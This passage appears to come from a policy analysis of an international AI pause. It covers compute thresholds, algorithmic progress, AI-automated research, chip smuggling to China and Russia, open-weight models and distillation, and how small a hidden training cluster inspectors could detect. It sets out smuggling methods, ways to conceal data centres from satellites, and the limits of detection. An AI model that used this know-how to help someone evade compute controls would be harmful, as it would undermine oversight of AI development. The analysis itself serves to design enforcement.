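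According to Kaplan's post, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Two of the four draft agreements prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, so they would have allowed all of these models under licence. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and these models took at most a hundred times that much. An outsider that kept to that limit would need about seven years to close a hundredfold gap if the computing needed fell by a factor of 1.9 a year, or two years if it fell by a factor of 10, provided it could also obtain Anthropic's methods and data or equally good ones.

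### Whether a compute cap slows progress by itself

If most improvements pay off only in larger training runs, stopping the growth of those runs also stops much of the apparent progress in methods. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training would hold for longer than Scher and colleagues think, and that a research ban is less necessary than they claim. Scher and colleagues base their case for the ban partly on the threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given ability, which includes gains from scaling up.

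A cap would also make new methods harder to find. The advantage of a scale-dependent method may be too small to notice in a small run, and some methods might look worse than the old ones until the run is large enough. A member of the team that trained GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Under a cap, nobody could legally run the large tests needed to find out which ideas work at scale. Gundlach and colleagues also expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially, whatever the reason for the limits.

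Forethought applies the same reasoning against Plan A, which would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while regulators hold back new methods. As runs grow, methods whose benefits depend on scale become easier to notice. If nobody had yet discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM a hundredfold at today's scale, and someone would soon notice. This is a strong objection to holding back new methods while compute grows. Covert projects might not benefit from everything the monitored projects find, since a method that helps only at 10³² FLOP is of little use to a project that can't approach that scale. But the covert project imagined in Plan A, with 500,000 chips, could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so it would be small only compared with the monitored projects.

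Forethought acknowledges that its evidence concerns pretraining loss, and that no comparable experiments exist for reinforcement learning, which may have produced the largest recent leap in ability. Past progress is also a weaker guide to future progress if each new scale of compute opens up a different set of possible discoveries.

The argument also applies less to an outsider, which needs only methods that work on the chips it has rather than at 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap still lets it test those methods at full size.

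### Better data and stronger teachers

Patel and Han found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, data contributed more than three times as much as improvements to the model. Both came from public sources, so an outsider could have downloaded them. A compute cap would not stop people from collecting and cleaning text. A research ban would slow that work only if it covered data, as Scher now proposes, and members also stopped publishing their data sets.

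Some data work may even favour small projects. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing. The most expensive data is harder for an outsider to get. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on material from human experts and on practice environments for reinforcement learning, and they do not release either.

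An outsider can reduce the compute it needs by training on a stronger model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Such savings look like algorithmic progress because researchers usually count only the compute for the smaller model. The savings are limited, since copying a stronger model does little to help the smaller one surpass it. Once a pause stopped the leading companies from training better models to copy, this source of improvement would run out, even without a ban on research.

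Better post-training could make existing models more capable. The review in Epoch AI's newsletter lists individual post-training methods that are each worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and estimates the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Reasoning models need more compute to run because they work through long chains of intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning also seems to do little for small or briefly trained models, so projects with few chips may gain little from using it on models they train themselves. However, an outsider with sixteen H100s could start from a large open-weight model that someone else has already pretrained and spend all its compute on the later stages, where nobody has measured how fast efficiency is improving.

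### AI systems that do the research

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The researchers think about 80% of the acceleration could come from Anthropic's greater use of AI in its own research (Marketplace, *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?*, 2026). Anthropic says its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive.

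The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI research explains the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that nobody credited coding agents then. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, shows none.

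The two explanations have different consequences for a pause. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning would be over, and outsiders would benefit from it only once, as they caught up. AI systems that do research could keep working during a pause as long as someone ran them, and the drafts let people go on using existing models. If these systems doubled the speed of research at a fixed amount of compute, a yearly improvement of 1.9× would become about 3.6×, which is faster than the rate that led Scher and colleagues to propose a research ban.

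It is less clear whether they could do this with few chips. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version of the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made no gains that were confirmed on checking. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the result is weak evidence of what today's models can do. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid run of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Training research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but people have overlooked simple ideas in training research for years.

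A project with sixteen chips would have to divide them between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. Anthropic had vastly more computing power for both when it achieved its speed-up, so the smaller project would probably see less of one. Its best chance would be for someone else's AI to make the discoveries first. If a rush of such discoveries came before a pause, many people would already have the new methods when the pause began, and a ban could only restrict further work.

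Automation also makes a research ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring perhaps a few thousand specialists, because they assume hardly anyone else can do the work. Once an AI model can do it, inspectors would also have to know what existing models are working on. Governments could interview specialists or retrain them for other work, but they can't do either with a copy of an open-weight model. Automation weakens a compute cap alone too, because people could use permitted chips to search for ways around it. The evidence from 2026 therefore strengthens the case for restricting research as well as compute.

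### A method nobody has found yet

Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of slow refinement with rare large jumps, of which the Transformer was by far the biggest. Yearly averages don't show this pattern. During most of a pause, the computing needed for a given ability might fall by less than twofold a year, and then a single discovery could cut it tenfold or more. A compute cap would delay that discovery and keep most of its value from outsiders if it needed large runs to be useful, but not if it worked well in small runs, as Byrnes expects of a method closer to the brain's.

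A very small experiment would have shown the Transformer's advantage. In the earlier version of the LSTM comparison, it was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 at full speed performs in one second. That result would not have shown how well the Transformer would scale, but it would have given anyone looking for a better design good reason to continue. No chip limit can prevent experiments of that size. A research ban could discourage people from trying them and publishing the results, but no past ban provides a measure of how many years that would gain.

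## How AI chips and trained models spread beyond the leading powers

A better training method helps outsiders only if they have chips to run it on or a trained model to start from. A few companies still own most of the world's AI chips, but enough chips are missing from official records to matter to an agreement that counts clusters of sixteen chips. Models spread much faster, because anyone with a copy can make another.

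### Who holds the world's AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese companies have another 1.12 million. The remaining 3.36 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI elsewhere treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3% of the world's stock.

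Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Ownership is becoming more concentrated, but total compute is growing so fast that everyone else also has far more than before. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Inspectors would have to worry about the absolute number of chips, and 3.36 million H100-equivalents would fill 210,000 clusters of sixteen. Nearly all of the other owners are presumably ordinary businesses.

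Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which is based on sales figures, company statements and press reports, has gaps that matter for a pause. It records who owns chips, not who uses them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. It also doesn't show where the chips are, since a company can build data centres abroad, and its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined.

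### How long it would take to replace the suppliers

An outsider that couldn't buy chips would have to make them without ASML's machines, TSMC's factories or the three companies that produce high-bandwidth memory. China has been trying to do this for years, with more money and engineers than any other country under such restrictions, so other outsiders would probably need at least as long as China does.

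The United States restricted sales to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, in 2019. Epoch AI expects that China won't have its own equivalents of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines until after 2030, more than eleven years after the first restrictions. Until then, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC can't print circuits finer than the 5-nanometre class. SMIC's densest process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use.

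Memory is currently the tighter limit. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that about a third of them will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

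Half of the 1.5 million chips avoid the problem by using a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC also makes these chips, the Ascend 950PR, without extreme-ultraviolet machines. So an outsider can avoid two of the well-known bottlenecks if it accepts a worse chip. The 950 series is about half as fast as an H100, which is four years older, and the slower memory makes the 950PR better suited to running models than to training them.

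Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. Making less than 4% of Nvidia's output is a severe handicap in a race with American companies, but a pause agreement must account for what the chips could do by themselves. If someone connected all these chips and ran them at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest prohibition threshold in the four drafts, in about 33 days.

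Nothing comparable is available for Iran or North Korea, and any figure for how long they would need is a guess. They would start without a company like SMIC or China's domestic market for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and probably for some years, because such factories are too large and complex. If much weaker chips became sufficient for dangerous AI, secret factories would become practical, but a hidden cluster of older chips would by then be easier to set up and harder to find.

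### What Chinese chips can do now

The best evidence on China's own hardware comes from Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs one of the country's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it could remove, and from that inferred the site's power supply and number of chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the estimate as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, using 170 megawatts and costing $6.4 billion.

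In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Tennessee site at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August, which matches that share. Epoch AI has since raised the figure to 1.5 million, which would reduce Horinger's share to about 5%. The gap with American sites should grow further, since Horinger may reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta expects to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site.

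China has plenty of electricity for such sites but is short of chips, so chip controls do restrict it. Though small compared with Colossus 2, Horinger could still finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under nine hours and a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a year, by the same calculation as before.

Chinese developers have adopted domestic chips faster for running models than for training them. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and software, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it to customers within hours of its release. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) counted 22 notable models built entirely in China, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. This is changing. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's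 *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But a former OpenAI employee recently found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

### How chips get past the controls

In a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate from press reports and online advertisements. They found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces for chips that the United States doesn't allow China to buy. Sellers told journalists that they used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. In 2024 the smuggled chips took weeks to arrive and cost little more than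 legal ones did in the United States.

The US government had few people enforcing its export controls. Its export control bureau had six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and, as of May 2024, reportedly two in-house Mandarin speakers. US law also gave companies little reason to investigate their customers, because an exporter who breaks the rules commits a crime only if they do so wilfully.

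Prosecutors and journalists have since uncovered much larger cases. The Justice Department charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent many of them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Customs records rarely match exactly, but bookkeeping differences can't easily explain a $3.2 billion gap.

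Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that the company's chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia sells to server makers, which sell to cloud companies and data centres, and Huang said the chips were diverted among "our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed resisted some inspections, but Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The Justice Department is still investigating.

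Nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents assumes that investigators discover about a quarter of diverted compute, but Epoch thought the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It based the one-quarter figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so a government trying to locate hidden clusters would have to guess how much compute there is to find.

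A treaty's controls might allow less smuggling than this. The United States didn't track most chips after they left the factory, whereas the draft treaties would have inspectors trace every new chip to a declared site. On 30 November Nvidia announced technology that reports where its chips are, and two bills in Congress would tighten export rules. These measures may make future smuggling harder, but they are less likely to help with chips that have already disappeared.

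A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. Renting this way was mostly legal until November 2026, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there.

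The threshold suits a policy of keeping China behind, but it is far too loose for a pause. In about 38 days, a cluster of 760 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would forbid.

### If China joins, and if it doesn't

Estimates of China's compute differ by a factor of four, partly because its stock grew during the year and partly because the estimates count different things.

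| Estimate | What it includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it | legal imports and Chinese chips | 1.12 million |
| The same, with Epoch AI's median for smuggling | also smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | about 1.8 million |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | also chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 4.6 million |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2027 | the same | 8.8 million |

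The last two figures come from a Washington think tank, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk, which made its own estimate in April, argued in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without a scheme that requires sellers and cloud companies to identify their customers.

If China were a member, its chip factories would be inspected along with TSMC's, and no outsider would have a large independent supplier. The Chinese government could also pursue the brokers, which foreign investigators can't do. Selling chips that the United States has banned from export is currently legal in China, and officials reportedly often ignore the trade even while they discourage companies from buying American chips. The main difficulty would then be verifying China's initial declaration of its chips. If Beijing declared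 1.5 million H100-equivalents on its territory when the true number was 2 million, American inspectors would have trouble proving the discrepancy. The undeclared half million would be as large as the covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

If China stayed outside the agreement, it wouldn't have to wait for better methods, unlike the outsiders considered in the argument about cheap computing. It already has enough chips to exceed the highest of the proposed limits, and it could sell its own chips to other states that hadn't joined. For now it has few to spare, as demand for the Ascend 950PR exceeds supply and has reportedly pushed up the chip's price by about 20%.

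The United States and its allies could still slow China down. According to the Institute for Progress, about 65% of the compute China will have in 2027 uses American-designed chips, and the rest would be roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, has delayed its GLM-5.5 model, and Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the new American rule could push it into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot, another developer, said that losing all its overseas compute could stretch the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year.

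It is less clear how long such pressure would work. The bank UBS expects domestic manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Huawei could still remain far behind Nvidia, as Epoch AI expects, because a country can make nearly all its own chips and still have few of them. By then, chip restrictions would do little to China except limit how fast its stock of chips could grow.

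### Russia, Iran, North Korea and private groups

The clearest evidence about a sanctioned state comes from Russia, which obtained nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, through an Indian pharmaceutical company in about six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Grunewald and Fist. At about $33,000 each, close to the 2025 price of an H100, these were probably advanced models. Customs records also show that $570 million of American chips of all kinds went from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million in 2021. Sanctions therefore haven't stopped Russia from buying far more than sixteen chips, at least while China and India stayed outside the sanctions.

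Evidence on Iran is indirect. At Huang's hearing, senators raised reports that Nvidia chips may have helped train AI for a Chinese satellite, which Iran allegedly used in an attack on American troops. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces tough questions from US lawmakers* reports that Huang thought it possible the satellite used older Nvidia technology. If the account is right, Iran benefited from AI without a cluster of its own, because another country had done the training. Iran could keep benefiting this way as long as a supplier with its own chips remained outside the agreement.

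Epoch AI's ownership data don't separate out Russia, Iran or North Korea. A chip that reached one of them through a foreign company would appear under that company's name or among the 3.36 million chips with other owners. The data can't show whether North Korea has thousands of advanced chips or none. They also don't show how many chips criminal networks and other private groups that aren't companies have. The largest privately owned clusters are impossible to hide and belong to firms such as SpaceXAI and Meta, which the United States can regulate.

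Past deliveries by smugglers may be a better guide to what a hidden buyer could get. The table combines cases from Epoch AI's list with the Russian case. It assumes that one buyer gets the whole batch, can connect the chips, and uses them at 40% of their top speed.

| Reported or alleged batch | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 older A100 chips handled by a merchant in Shenzhen | 19 | 4 years | 4,200 years |
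| A single company's order from a Chinese vendor | 300, if H100s | 3 months | 260 years |
| One broker's $120 million order | 2,400 | 12 days | 33 years |
| Russian purchases through India | 9,000, if H100s | 3 days | 9 years |
| Chips missing from Megaspeed's sites | 111,000 | 6 hours | 9 months |
| Chips that Supermicro staff allegedly diverted | 141,000 | 5 hours | 7 months |

The small merchant's stock would already exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A well-funded criminal group could plausibly have bought 300 chips in 2024, and a state could have bought thousands. But only the two largest schemes involved enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, and both supplied, or allegedly supplied, a Chinese market with many buyers. If dangerous AI takes that much compute, Russia's purchases would have to grow about ninefold to complete the training run in a year.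 If it takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the purchases were already enough to complete it in about a month.

Larger orders attract more attention. The broker's order for 2,400 H100s was so big that Nvidia staff had to visit the site where the buyer was supposed to install them. A buyer could avoid such visits by placing many small orders, but would then have to deal with more sellers, any of whom might disclose the purchases.

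### Cheaper chips

A fixed budget also buys more computing each year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips companies buy has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance.

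If computing speed per dollar rose 49% a year, the speed of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $68,000 in 2030. If methods also improved by a factor of 1.9 a year, the cost of reaching a given ability would fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. Better methods alone would take about seven years to achieve the same reduction. A budget that is far too small for a private group today could therefore become adequate fairly soon if chip sales continued as they are.

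An agreement that tracked new chips and restricted work on better ones would stop much of this decline in cost. Outsiders would have to buy from the stock still in circulation. In China, smuggled servers have sometimes sold for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and even a doubled price offsets less than two years of the decline. The premium would probably be much higher if China helped to suppress the trade. But delay helps outsiders, because each year before an agreement starts adds many cheaper chips to the stock that inspectors would have to find, and later controls can't easily undo that.

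### Starting from someone else's model

Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, partly to win users abroad, so an outsider can start with a model it could never have afforded to train.

Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. From January to May 2026, the strongest open-weight models trailed the strongest closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of AI abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months, according to the blog solresol. In September, Mozilla estimated three to six months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, suggests the gap may grow to as much as nine months because of the new chip rules and obstacles to distillation. On the index it cites, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47,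 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

These estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests, and a small average lag can hide a larger one in an ability that worries governments. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the programming and other multi-step work that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. But *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

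Chinese companies stay close to their American competitors partly by distilling American models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. China has rejected such accusations, and Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have disrupted attempts to distill their models, and OpenAI linked some of the attempts on its models to people associated with Moonshot.

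The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, but that Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. Heffernan writes that, by the institute's reasoning, the difference in training compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months without distillation, so distillation closes about half of that gap. The estimate is rough, since Chinese developers may also have better methods than it assumes.

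The 13-month figure would underestimate how long an outsider needs to catch up during a pause. A sixteenfold difference equals 13 months only if the leaders' combined gains from more chips and better methods are about thirteenfold a year. If an outsider's stock of chips stopped growing and only its methods improved, by 1.9 to 3 times a year, it would need between two and a half and a little over four years to make up the same difference. It could shorten this by distilling the leaders' existing models, which people could go on using under most of the drafts. Companies would therefore have to keep guarding against distillation during a pause.

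### Running a model and training a better one

Cheap hardware can also soon run capable models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card, which cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The delay may be somewhat longer in practice, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for the tests that researchers use. For those who rent computing, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell about five- to tenfold a year.

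Training a model takes vastly more computing than running one. DeepSeek's V4 has up to a trillion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, or word fragment, it produces. At one byte per parameter, the whole model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A cluster of sixteen H100s, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory and could just hold it.

The standard approximations for the computing involved are:

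running compute per token = 2 × parameters in use

training compute = 6 × parameters in use × number of training tokens

Producing one token therefore takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can do in a tiny fraction of a second. Assuming training used 30 trillion tokens, it would take about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same sixteen chips would need 33 years to do that, so a group with only those chips could run the model today but could not realistically build it.

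If a published model can already help someone attack computer networks or make a pathogen, banning new training runs won't prevent that. 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to have one as good within months of Mythos's release. If a Chinese company published such a model before a pause began, private groups could run it throughout the pause, and perhaps on a single gaming card a year or so later. Governments would then have to rely on protections other than the pause.

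An outsider that wants superintelligence has to build a more capable model than those it can download. It can train an existing model further, which takes much less computing than training one from scratch, but the experience of Chinese companies suggests this has limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, says distillation mainly helps with the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on rented computing affect the large pretraining runs behind the next generation. Zhipu and Moonshot have strong models of their own and experienced staff, but losing access to foreign chips could still delay their next flagship models by months or more than a year. A private group that started from the same published weights would have neither their staff nor their remaining chips.

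## How small a hidden project can be found, and how long a pause could last

An outsider with enough chips must also hide them from inspectors and foreign intelligence services while it works. How long a pause can last depends largely on how big a project can stay hidden and how many years pass before a project of that size can build dangerous AI.

### The three enforcement problems

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten published a systematic attempt to find that size. They start from the principle that inspectors must control chips wherever there are enough to break an agreement. Enforcers must then stop people from misusing chips at monitored sites, get every new chip into such a site, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

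Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitored chips to remain manageable however little compute dangerous AI requires, because inspectors would check each chip individually and could cut power to the whole building as a last resort. Monitoring would cost more as the compute requirement falls, because more companies and states could break the agreement. Older and general-purpose chips are a partial exception because they lack built-in security features, and nobody yet knows whether external monitoring devices could cover all of them.

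Governments can control the supply of new chips because so few factories make them, and can halt production if tracking fails. Thefts in transit would matter more if a handful of chips were enough to do harm, but governments could still track the rest.

Hidden chips are the exception. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more buildings of that size to check. It also employs fewer people and produces fewer permits, invoices and rumours. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to reach its enforcement breaking point first. If no new chips leak out, inspectors have to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, but any they miss can still be used to violate it.

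Most proposals concentrate on monitored and new chips, which are easier to deal with than hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into 34 types, of which 15 deal with monitored chips, 11 with new chips and 8 with hidden chips. The drafts by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues (including Koopmanschap) contain no measure for finding hidden chips.

### What inspectors can see at each size

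Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment as well as a large, steady power supply. Both are harder to spot at smaller sites. The table's building statistics come from Koopmanschap and Barten and are for the United States.

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous power draw | 10 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 0.1 megawatts |
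| Typical cooling equipment | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | air-cooled chillers | a few ordinary air-conditioning units |
| How common similar equipment is | 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower | 3% of all commercial buildings have central chillers | 43% of all commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning |
| Known data centres worldwide that draw at least this much power | 335 to 1,325 | between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

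Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are found on 43% of very large buildings but are rare on buildings that small, so a satellite analyst would notice one there. A site with 1,000 chips needs the same kind of chiller as a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container and have no distinctive equipment.

Electricity records are less helpful than the table suggests, because many other businesses use power around the clock. At 10 megawatts, inspectors would have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines (the United States alone has at least 137 such mines). At 0.1 megawatts, they would have to rule out millions of ordinary customers, such as shops with large refrigerators. But inspectors could also consider a site's appearance, and a small building that used as much electricity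 as a paper mill would be worth visiting.

The best direct test used a computer program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It identified every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. That fits the account of cooling equipment, but four sites are very few. None drew between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's true limit could be a site with 4,000 chips rather than 10,000. A program that scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would also leave inspectors with a thousand innocent sites to check.

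The limit also depends on who made the site's chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as much power per unit of computing as Koopmanschap and Barten assume. A hidden site with similar chips would reach 10 megawatts at fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, so a country that had to rely on its own hardware would be easier to catch.

Satellites are already available, and in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could be using both ordinary and infrared images to find data centres within a year. Infrared may help because a data centre that runs constantly stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. But they think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and it may be hard to tell data centres from other industrial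 buildings. Confirming what a site is used for would require a visit or another source of information.

Independent researchers have located only a small part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI has identified sites that hold about 15% of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's total. An earlier Epoch AI data set covered 10 to 20% of the world's GPU clusters by computing power in early 2025, including 43% of Meta's but none of Apple's, and its coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor. These projects looked mainly for big sites and relied on public sources, so an intelligence agency should do much better. But many of the sites they found belong to companies that willingly announced them.

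### Sites that somebody hides on purpose

The table covers only owners who aren't trying to hide. An owner who knows what inspectors look for can suppress or disguise many of the signs, though this costs some money and makes the site somewhat less efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective for finding a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and as ineffective for finding one of 10,000. They conclude that inspectors can find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but can't rule out hidden ones of between 10,000 and 100,000.

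Hiding 100,000 chips would still be hard. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that even a well-funded state would have to spend heavily to put that many in an unusual place, and that the project would be most visible during construction.

Ownership records give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order of a million chips worldwide to remain unaccounted for after researchers have traced as many as they can to an owner. This limit is weak, since the covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario has only half that many chips. A single violator is unlikely to own most of the untraced chips, but the records can't rule it out.

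People may be better sources than satellites. A site with 10,000 chips needs builders, electricians, engineers and researchers, and any of them could talk. Koopmanschap and Barten think only interviews, whistleblowers and documents have some chance of revealing a 100-chip site, even if nobody tries to hide it. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at sixteen chips, about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find. Its timetable has authorities finding every cluster of 1,000 chips within ten days, which satellite evidence gives little support to. The search would therefore have to rely on sales records and informants, and nobody has tested how well those work against a government that controls both.

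Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 comes from a single piece of open research, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not that it fails below it. They say that concealment is under-investigated, and that they leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what happens after someone finds a violation. They consider hidden chips the weakest point but don't recommend putting all research effort there, because the other two problems may be easier to make progress on.

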